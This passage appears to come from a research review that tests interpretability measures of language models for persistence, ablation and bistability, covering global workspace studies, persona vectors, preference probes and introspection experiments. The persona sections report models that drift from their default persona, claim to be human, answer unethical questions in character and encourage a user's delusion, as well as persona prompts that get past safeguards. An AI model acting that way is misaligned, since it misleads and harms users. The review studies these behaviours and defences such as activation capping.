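| 0.95 | about 27 turns | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

With the highest inertia, the half-life is longer than the whole conversation, so a failure to recover is expected from slow decay. The area is positive even for $\mu=0$, where the update rule has almost no memory. It compares the mood before its lowest point with the mood after it, when the conversation had changed, rather than comparing two histories under the same input.

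The agent as a whole could still be bistable, because the mood affects the model's replies and the replies affect the next estimate. If a low mood led to replies gloomy enough to keep it low, and a high mood led to replies cheerful enough to keep it high, both moods could last. To test this, Subaharan could start some runs with a high mood and others with a low one, then continue each with the same neutral conversation for several half-lives.

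Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, regards hysteresis as a measurable sign of something like a subjective perspective. The agent is a small network that moves around a grid and predicts what it will observe. Pae made part of its internal state change slowly by mixing each new value with the previous one and penalising rapid change in training. During the test, the noisiest and quietest parts of the grid swapped places every 40 steps. The slow state followed a different path depending on the direction of the swap, while the agent's choice of actions reacted faster.

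The state is slow by design, so it will lag behind any change. The two paths also start from different states and lead to different conditions, so their shapes could differ even if each arrangement of the grid had only one stable state. Pae also used intervals of 20 and 80 steps, which goes some way towards the sweep at several speeds. A test of bistability would require the agent to reach the same arrangement from two different histories and stay there until any lag had passed.

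Kelly proposes an asymmetry coefficient but reports no data for it. Before researchers use a coefficient like this as evidence of bistability, they should calculate it for a system known to lag without being bistable, such as Subaharan's update rule with a high $\mu$ and a constant range of inputs. If the coefficient stays large for that system even when the input changes very slowly, it can't distinguish inertia from a second stable state.

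## Applying the tests to measures of a global workspace

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how the brain makes information available for thought and speech. In his account, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision or movement for example, which work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a shared store of limited capacity that broadcasts it to the other processors. A person can then talk about it, reason with it or act on it.

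All three tests can check predictions of global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the entry of information into the workspace "ignition". About a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across many regions. Activity from a weaker stimulus quickly dies away. A stimulus at the threshold may cause ignition on some trials and not on others, so the distribution of activity across trials has two peaks. The contents of a workspace should therefore outlast the stimulus, and their entry should be all-or-none. Removing the workspace should harm flexible reasoning more than routine processing.

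### Finding the J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a workspace in the Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company Anthropic develops. People can report what is in their workspace, so the researchers searched for directions that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the stream at the last layer, at that token and every later one:

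$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over } t,\ t' \ge t \text{ and } 1{,}000 \text{ prompts}.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final stream into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation with a large projection onto the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", on average over many contexts. The averaging is meant to exclude directions that promote the word in only one text.

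There are more of these directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. In roughly the first third of the layers the lens gave meaningless words, and in the last few it gave the next word of the output. The supposed workspace lies between these two groups of layers, from about layer 38 to layer 92 on a scale of 0 to 100.

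The researchers chose these directions for their effect on words, so it wouldn't be surprising if changing them changed what the model says. It is more informative to test whether the model also uses them in reasoning it doesn't put into words, and whether the rest of the activation could do the same job.

### Swapping the contents

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the spider and ant directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

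Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model computed the new answer from the swapped concept. This is evidence against the possibility that the ant direction contained a little of "6", which would have let the model answer without working anything out from "ant".

To test whether the J-space is special, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to build a direction for each concept without using the lens. They split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately in two tasks. In one task the model named an item it had been told to think of, and in the other it answered two-step questions.

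| What the researchers swapped | Named item followed the swap | Two-step answer followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The first column counts a trial if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, while the second counts it only if the new answer was the most likely one. In both columns, the J-space part had much more influence than the remainder, even though it carried only about 6 to 7% of the concept's variance in the first task and 10 to 15% in the second. The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

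A further experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. Swaps can therefore expose a weakness of probes, which would have given similar readings whether or not the model was using the information.

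These swaps give weaker evidence of broadcast. If the J-space broadcasts "France", replacing it with "China" should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. The researchers tried this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap, so the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

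### Removing the workspace

The researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a band of layers, by setting the activation's projection onto each direction to zero. They left out the directions for words among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because ablating those might simply have prevented the model from saying its answer. They used three strengths of ablation, each covering a different range of layers. Because they also ablated later layers in the band, those layers had less opportunity to restore what an earlier layer had lost.

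Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all the two-step questions correctly, but the heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. In another set of fourteen tasks, even the heaviest ablation had little effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. But it reduced performance on ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, translation and sonnets to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Ablation impaired performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, as one would expect if written steps can partly substitute for the workspace.

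This fits the theory, but the unaffected tasks may be more robust. Most of them offer the model a few options or a passage to copy from, so a damaged model could still get many of them right. The impaired tasks mostly require it to produce an answer of its own. An ablation outside the J-space that harmed the first group and spared the second would complete a double dissociation. For the two-step questions and ordinary text, the researchers also removed random directions. This comparison is fair only if removing random directions takes away as much of the activation. It may not, because the real ablation always removes the most active directions.

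Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment showing a double dissociation within the J-space. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the France direction in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. Ablating the direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early layers therefore seem to matter for suppressing the word and the later ones for producing it. The experiment dissociates two stages of the J-space, but does not dissociate the J-space from the rest of the model.

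Ablating attention heads gave better evidence of broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copy J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully from one token to another. When they set these heads to zero, 67% of the lens's top 25 words survived at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, and removing random heads caused no such fall. Some heads therefore seem to specialise in distributing J-space contents.

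### How long the contents last

In the brain, loops of neurons that excite one another keep information in the workspace. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, and Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a key difference. They think a transformer may partly make up for it because its successive layers can carry out steps in sequence and the text it generates feeds back into its later computation.

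The J-space can hold a concept while the model writes about something else. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens halfway through "crookedly". But the instruction was still in the prompt, so the model could have recomputed the concept from it at every token. In this kind of test, the target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction.

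Lists of words show what displaces the contents. When the model read 80 unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and one or two in any single layer. When the 80 words came from one category, the lens soon showed nearly the whole category, including words the model hadn't reached yet. When colours followed eight animals, a single colour cleared most of the animals.

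Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a new category clears the old contents and that more tokens alone do not. However, each new word within a category could renew the contents. To test whether the contents last without renewal, they could follow the animal words with neutral filler that belongs to no category and see how quickly the animals fade from the workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that combines persistence with ablation. In humans and other animals, learning that one stimulus predicts another seems to require awareness if the two are a second or two apart. Jack Lindsey, one of Gurnee's co-authors, proposed an equivalent for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion when many words came between the two, but not when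 they were adjacent. One would expect this if the J-space retains the first word until the end, but the model doesn't have to retain it, because it can attend to "violin" at any distance. The ablation may instead have made it harder to find the right earlier word among the distractors.

### Ambiguous words and ignition

In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown ignition in the J-space. They asked for tests with inputs of graded strength, to see whether the J-space switched on abruptly while earlier layers responded gradually. The Anthropic team was still working on its paper and added experiments in response.

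In one of these, the researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' starting vectors:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, it measured what fraction of the distance the activation had moved from its position for pure $B$ (0) to its position for pure $A$ (1). In early layers this fraction rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38, where the workspace is supposed to begin, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. The measurement doesn't use the lens, so finding the change at the same depth is some evidence that the model's processing really changes there.

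Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space quickly settles on one of the two possibilities, but they say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The result closely resembles the stable regions that other researchers found between the activations of two prompts. A steep threshold without memory would produce the same pattern, since each blend in each sentence leads to a single outcome. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the responses had two peaks, but these came from different prompts, whereas in the brain two peaks can come from repeating a single stimulus.

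A direct intervention could show whether the workspace layers drive the activation towards one country. The researchers could set the share to 0.4 or 0.6 at layer 50 and let the rest of the model run. If 0.4 moved towards 0 and 0.6 moved towards 1, intermediate values would be unstable in those layers. If both stayed where they were, the earlier layers must have pushed the activation towards one country. To look for hysteresis, the researchers would have to vary the history as well, for instance by putting a series of blends in one text, with $\alpha$ rising in one run and falling in another. Even then, the runs could differ without a second stable state, because the model could use the earlier sentences as evidence about which country comes next.

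### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tries to measure ignition with a single number. Rahbar trained probes at every layer of 12 models to read properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and repeated this with different shares of the input masked. The next step was to fit an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy at each level of masking:

$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

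Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\ell_0$ is the layer at which accuracy has risen halfway, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the rise. The index is $\beta$ averaged over tasks and levels of masking. It was 130.0 for nine ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar takes this as a sign that attention provides the global broadcast that the theory requires. In a control with randomly shuffled labels, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information about the sentences.

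But the curve plots the response against layer, with the stimulus held fixed, when it should plot the response against stimulus strength. In the brain experiments that inspired the index, the response rises steeply as the stimulus gets stronger. Rahbar predicted that stronger signals would give steeper curves, but they didn't. Several models had their highest index when most or all of the input was masked.

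The values are also too high to interpret. By the formula, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its rise within $4.39/\beta$ layers, which is about 0.03 of a layer for an index of 130. Probes can only measure accuracy at whole layers. If the midpoint lies halfway between two layers, a curve with $\beta = 20$ has completed more than 99.9% of its rise by the next layer, so it fits the data almost as well as a curve with $\beta = 130$. Of 504 fits, 116 reached Rahbar's upper limit of 300, mostly where little of the input was left. Excluding them lowered the averages to 77.2 for the transformers and 36.4 for Mamba, which leaves a gap that is hard to interpret.

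Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The two Mamba models score 111.5 and 78.9 individually, so their average couldn't be 68.7 if it used the same fits. Pythia-1.4B scores 175.7 in the main comparison but close to zero late in its training, in an analysis with only 200 sentences per task. The index may therefore depend as much on the fitting as on the model.

A steep rise across layers, even if reliably measured, would show that a property becomes readable within a few layers, which could happen because one layer computes it. It wouldn't show bistability, because the index doesn't involve comparing different starting states.

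Huginn-3.5B is more interesting because it is a looped model. Its index was 234.8 over repetitions of its block of layers and 111.0 over depth. Researchers could test it for bistability in the same way as the Attractor Model, by starting it from many states with the input fixed.

### A broadcast that nothing uses

A model can have all the parts of a workspace without using them. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show this with small models they built around an explicit workspace. Their main design has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. The model has to combine the two to answer "Where is the football?" The modules compete to write to the workspace, which then sends the same message to all of them.

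Their protocol has four steps. The first sets every broadcast to zero, to see whether the answers depend on it. The second replaces a message with one from a different story, to find out what the receiving module does with it. Suppose that in the original story Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. When the message from the other story arrives, the answer depends on how the receiving module uses it:

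| What the receiving module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Passes on the answer from the other story | Kitchen |
| Learns that Bill has the football and looks him up in its own memory | Hospital |

Only the last of these is the kind of computation the theory describes. Ablation can't distinguish it from passing on a finished answer, because both fail when the channel is cut.

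In four models of the main design, zeroing the broadcast reduced correct answers from 2,006 to 488 out of 2,048 on questions that needed both memories. On questions that needed only one, accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. Transplanting a message produced the combined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, compared with 9 without the transplant.

The third step shows that the message works by changing the receiving module's memory query, and so what the module looks up. With the transplanted message still in place, He and Wu restored only the original query, which brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the changed query, they reproduced the effect of the transplant, again in 2,047 cases.

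In the last step, they trained two models in which three modules received the same message and stored people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting one message made all three modules give their own combined answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without the transplant.

Other models gave very different results:

| Model | Broadcast set to zero | Message from another story |
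|---|---|---|
| Trained so that only the sender could work out the answer | Fails | Passes on the other story's answer in 511 of 512 cases |
| Same design, ordinary training data | Fails | Combines the message with its own memory in 512 of 512 |
| One module can read every record (two models) | Still right in 2,017 of 2,048 cases | No output changes in 2,048 cases |
| Second route between the memories (two models) | Loses 22 and 6 of 512 answers | 76 and 134 of 512 outputs become the combined answer |

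The models in the third row show most clearly how a measure of a workspace can mislead. They have four modules, competition for entry and a broadcast to every module, and they answered every held-out question correctly. They would have passed a checklist of workspace features. But one module could read all the facts, so it worked out the answers alone and the broadcast made no difference. Setting the broadcast to zero did cause 31 errors, possibly because the modules don't normally receive zero as a message.

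The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from ablation alone that the workspace hardly matters. Ablation can have little effect because a second route can take over. The transplants changed far more answers than random changes of the same size, which produced the combined answer in only 3 and 2 cases.

He and Wu suggest the J-space as a natural next subject for such tests. The swap from France to China shows that the model can use a J-lens direction that researchers insert, but a transplant from another prompt would test the contents that the model produces itself. For example, researchers could take the J-space contents from a question about the language of China and put them into a question about the capital of France. The answer "Paris" would suggest that the model didn't use the transplanted contents, and "Chinese" would suggest that they already contained an answer.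 "Beijing" would mean that the model had combined China with the question about a capital. However, "Paris" would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the J-space, because a large model has many other routes for the same information.

The protocol doesn't test persistence or ignition. In the main design, the workspace and the modules' states reset after every token. Models that gave every module a fixed, equal share of the workspace still combined messages with their own memories, so competition for entry wasn't necessary for using the contents.

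### Organisation and experience

If a model's workspace passed the tests, this would support the claim that the model is organised so that a small set of contents is available to many processes, flexible reasoning depends on that set, and perhaps the set lasts and switches between distinct states. Philosophers call this kind of availability access consciousness. Whether a model has experiences is a question about phenomenal consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how the two kinds of consciousness are related.

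Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace, and that the apparent extra problem of experience will disappear as scientists explain the mechanism. They think Claude has many of the relevant ingredients, but point out that it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They expect some critics to argue that the theory must be wrong because Claude has a workspace and obviously no experience. Both sides could accept every measurement in this section, since they disagree about whether this kind of organisation is enough for experience.

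The effect of ablation on a model's reports of experience doesn't show whether the model has experiences either. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions in the early workspace layers, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 described their own stream of consciousness in much more mechanical language. Other perturbations of the same size had little effect. But the ablated models' language also became more mechanical when they described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The ablation made the models less inclined to write about anyone's experience, and a model could write about experience whether or not it had any of its own.

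## Applying the tests to measures of persona, preference and introspection

Researchers usually defend a measure of persona or preference by steering, which means adding the measured direction to the model's activations and showing that its behaviour changes as expected. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that the state lasts, that the model normally depends on it, or that it has two stable forms.

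### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A persona vector is a model's average activation in replies that show a trait minus its average in replies that don't. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), software takes a description of a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (insincere flattery), and writes some prompts to bring out the trait and others to suppress it.

Steering Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the evil vector made them talk about unethical acts. The projection onto the vector was also high just before evil replies, so it predicted the persona. However, the prompts ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, so the projection may partly reflect the prompt's instructions.

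In the nearest thing to an ablation, Anthropic trained models on data that gave them bad traits, then subtracted the persona vector while the models generated text. The traits weakened, but the models also did worse on a general knowledge test, so general damage may explain some of the effect. An ablation would also remove only the activation's projection onto the vector, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push that projection past zero and towards the opposite trait.

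Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five versions of its instructions. The researchers averaged the activations over replies in which the model really took on the role, and computed

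$$v = \text{average for the default Assistant} - \text{average over the roles}.$$

A high projection onto $v$ means that the model is behaving as it usually does. Steering the other way made all three models more willing to give up their identity as an AI. Qwen then tended to claim to be human, in one case born in São Paulo, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters and Llama did both about equally. The low end of the axis therefore isn't a single persona. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon leads to more harmful replies.

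### Is persona drift graded?

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The projection stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. These curves are averages, so they could hide sudden drops in single conversations.

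To find out what moves the model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, then used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where it was before.

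A persona with no memory could produce both figures. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise. If the positions predicted from successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message would explain about 12% of the variance in the change in position. But the figures don't rule out memory either, because the simulated users were responding to the model, and a model that had drifted might have prompted messages that kept it there.

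In one conversation, Qwen began in the persona of a broker of inside information, with a low projection. Questions about its invented background lowered the projection further, while requests for explanations raised it. Qwen consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but after enough explanations its projection was back in the Assistant's range, and it refused a question about fake passports in half of its attempts. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". However, the user's questions were pushing the model towards the Assistant, so a system that only follows its input would have recovered too.

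In another experiment, models played one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then all received the same harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This comes close to the bistability test of starting a system from two sides, but the role's instructions were still in the text, and the experiment ended after the second turn.

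So far, drift looks more like a graded state that follows the conversation than like two self-sustaining states. Lu and colleagues didn't test for bistability in this paper. A researcher could test for it by having one copy of the model discuss a user's emotional problems and another discuss code, then sending both the same twenty neutral messages. If the projections stayed apart and recovered from small pushes, that would suggest two stable states. However, the model might sustain them only by treating its earlier replies as evidence, which would fit Bigelow and colleagues' account of sudden persona changes.

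### Restricting the persona

Lu and colleagues also prevented the projection from falling below a threshold $\tau$, a method they call activation capping:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $v$ has length one. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 8 stays at 8 because it is already above $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the Assistant's average and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

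Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The researchers also replayed several conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening an AI, but it gave more measured answers when capped.

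Capping works like a partial ablation, since it removes departures from the Assistant in only one direction. Test scores didn't change, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the drop in harmful replies. A low projection on the axis therefore seems to contribute to these replies, but more than 40% of them remained, so many didn't depend on it at the capped layers. The 60% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test. Capping random directions with changes of equal size would show how much of the effect is specific to the axis.

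The cap stayed on at every token, so these results don't show whether the persona would return without it. A researcher could lift the cap halfway through a conversation and continue with neutral messages. If the projection fell again, something other than the capped activations would have preserved the persona, most likely the text or the cached results of earlier layers.

### A probe trained on choices

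Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from behaviour instead of descriptions of a trait. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let the model choose which one to do. From the choices they estimated a utility for every task, so that the model tends to choose the task with the higher utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the residual stream $x$ at the end of the prompt:

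$$\hat\mu = w^\top x + b.$$

The weights $w$ form the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics that the researchers had left out of training. Probes trained on the activations of a separate text-encoding model did worse, which suggests that the preference probe uses information beyond the subject of the task.

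A stronger check is whether the same probe tracks the model's preferences when its persona changes. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be an evil character who enjoys causing harm. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's utilities would have had a correlation of about −0.15 with the evil persona's. The probe trained on the Assistant had a correlation of +0.24. That is a real improvement, but the probe explains only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

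The researchers also gave Gemma replies that fulfilled harmful requests and replies that fulfilled harmless versions of them. Gemma's probe scores averaged 4.5 points lower for the harmful replies when it was the Assistant, but 1.2 points higher when it was the evil persona. In Qwen, the gap narrowed under the evil persona but didn't reverse.

Transfer almost disappeared when the persona came from training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and applied the Assistant's probe to it, which gave a correlation of −0.10. Applying the sadist's probe to the Assistant gave 0.05. But a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B showed some transfer to personas that other researchers had trained into the model, so the result may depend on the model, the persona or the method of training.

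### One vector, different effects

When the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%. The change was only 6% of the activation's usual length. Across all six other personas, the average range was about 5% to 95%.

In open-ended conversation, the effect of steering with the vector depended on the persona. The evil persona's average evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale with a minimum of 1, while the Assistant's stayed at 1.02 at every steering strength. This makes sense if the vector represents what the current persona favours rather than a fixed kind of content. A high reading therefore doesn't show whether what the model favours is harmful unless one also knows which persona is active.

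Steering barely worked in Qwen. At comparable strengths, it changed the probability of choosing the steered task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 points in Gemma, even though the probe was more accurate in Qwen. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.

In an ablation test, Gilg and colleagues removed the projection onto the preference vector from every token in Gemma and had the model repeat its choices. It made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the vector at the layer where steering had worked best. So although steering with the vector can change Gemma's choices, the model can usually make the same choices without it.

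Redundancy is a plausible explanation. After removing the vector, the researchers could train new probes that predicted utilities almost as well for similar tasks, though much less well for unfamiliar topics. The second direction found this way also correlated with the preferences of other personas nearly as strongly as the first (median 0.55 versus 0.58). A fairer test of necessity would ablate several such directions together.

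The control is also puzzling, because removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference vector, with agreement of only 75 to 96%. A random direction usually makes up so little of an activation that removing it should have little effect. The random directions used here may overlap with a large component of the activation that the model relies on, in which case the two ablations didn't remove equal amounts.

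Transplanting activations had a much clearer effect. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at the end of the user's message, and inserted them into the original run. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller experiment, the transplant changed the choice about 84% of the time when the receiving prompt contained the same tasks, and still did so about 31% of the time when both tasks were unrelated to the originals. The activations therefore partly encoded a position, such as "choose the second one", rather than a preference for a particular task.

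The study doesn't show whether a preference persists without its cause. When the researchers moved the evil persona's instructions to an earlier message, steering still controlled its choices almost as well, but the model could still attend to the instructions. To test persistence, researchers would have to replace the cached instructions with neutral ones and measure the utilities again. The steep change from 1% to 99% isn't evidence of bistability either, because it came from separate runs at each steering strength.

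### Detecting an injected concept

In experiments on introspection, the researcher already knows what is in the activations, having put it there, and tests whether the model can report it. Jack Lindsey (2025) used this approach, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a Claude model's activations when a user asked it to talk about a word and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts, added the resulting vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

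To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect anything. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so the vectors didn't simply make the model agreeable.

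Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because the injection continued while the model replied. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

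A persistence test can separate these abilities by stopping the injection before the model answers. The vector can then no longer directly make the model say "bread", and its only remaining trace is in the altered keys and values from earlier tokens. If correct naming falls sharply but detection doesn't, naming depended mainly on continued injection, and the remaining trace is enough for detection but not for naming. If both fall, detection also needed continued injection.

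Lindsey ran a related test of persistence. He put an unexpected word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked in the next message whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. When he had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant it. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have passed through the cache. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have a similar effect. But the trace that the injection left in the cache may simply have made "bread" seem a natural response to the earlier text, without representing an intention.

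These experiments provide less evidence on ablation and bistability. Macar and colleagues (2026) came closer to an ablation when they found that suppressing certain features made models report injections more often, which suggests that those features normally inhibit such reports. Lindsey varied injection strength only in separate trials, which can't reveal hysteresis.

### A failed replication

An independent researcher tried Lindsey's experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model with public weights, and had no successes in 400 trials. The model also gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. After weak injections it wrote coherent text but didn't mention the concept, and after strong ones it repeated the word in nonsensical text. Other layers and intermediate strengths gave the same result.

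The 400 trials covered several combinations of concept, strength and prompt, with 20 trials for each. If the true success rate for one combination had been 20%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been about 1%. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if the researcher tried a suitable layer and strength.

The replication used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", while Lindsey's main comparison used 50 words. It also stored the model's weights in a less precise eight-bit format, injected the vectors with different software and used a different model to judge the replies. The failure shows that a large model with ordinary post-training doesn't automatically have this ability, but it leaves open whether Claude succeeds because of its training, its size or these differences in method.

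### A trace without a report

Rubin and colleagues compared what a probe can find with what a model can report. They gave OLMo 3 32B a nine-sentence version of Hahami and colleagues' task, in which the model has to identify the sentence the researchers altered, and trained a linear probe to identify it from the model's activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
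|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the location was almost perfectly readable, but the model couldn't report it, so the later improvement in its answers required more than the information being present. Accuracy also depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered. In the released model, it was 89.6% for layer 0 and 37.7% for layer 6, so a low score at one layer is not good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

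The trace appears even in untrained networks. In three networks with random weights, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time after 256 more tokens, compared with about 11% without an injection. Attention carries some information forward without any training, so a persistent trace is weak evidence that a model has learned to maintain a state.

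### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering can produce the expected behaviour by putting the model into a state it would hardly ever reach on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of attention heads while a model performs a task. A Qwen model had to change verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish.

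The researchers ran each model on two prompts, one with correct examples and one with the answers shuffled among the examples. They then tried four ways to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt. The percentages below compare each method's improvement with the first method's. Improvement is the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative.

| Change at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
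|---|---|---|
| Activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its effective strength | 54% | 82% |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. The effective function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors therefore didn't work by recreating the activation the model normally has there when it performs the task.

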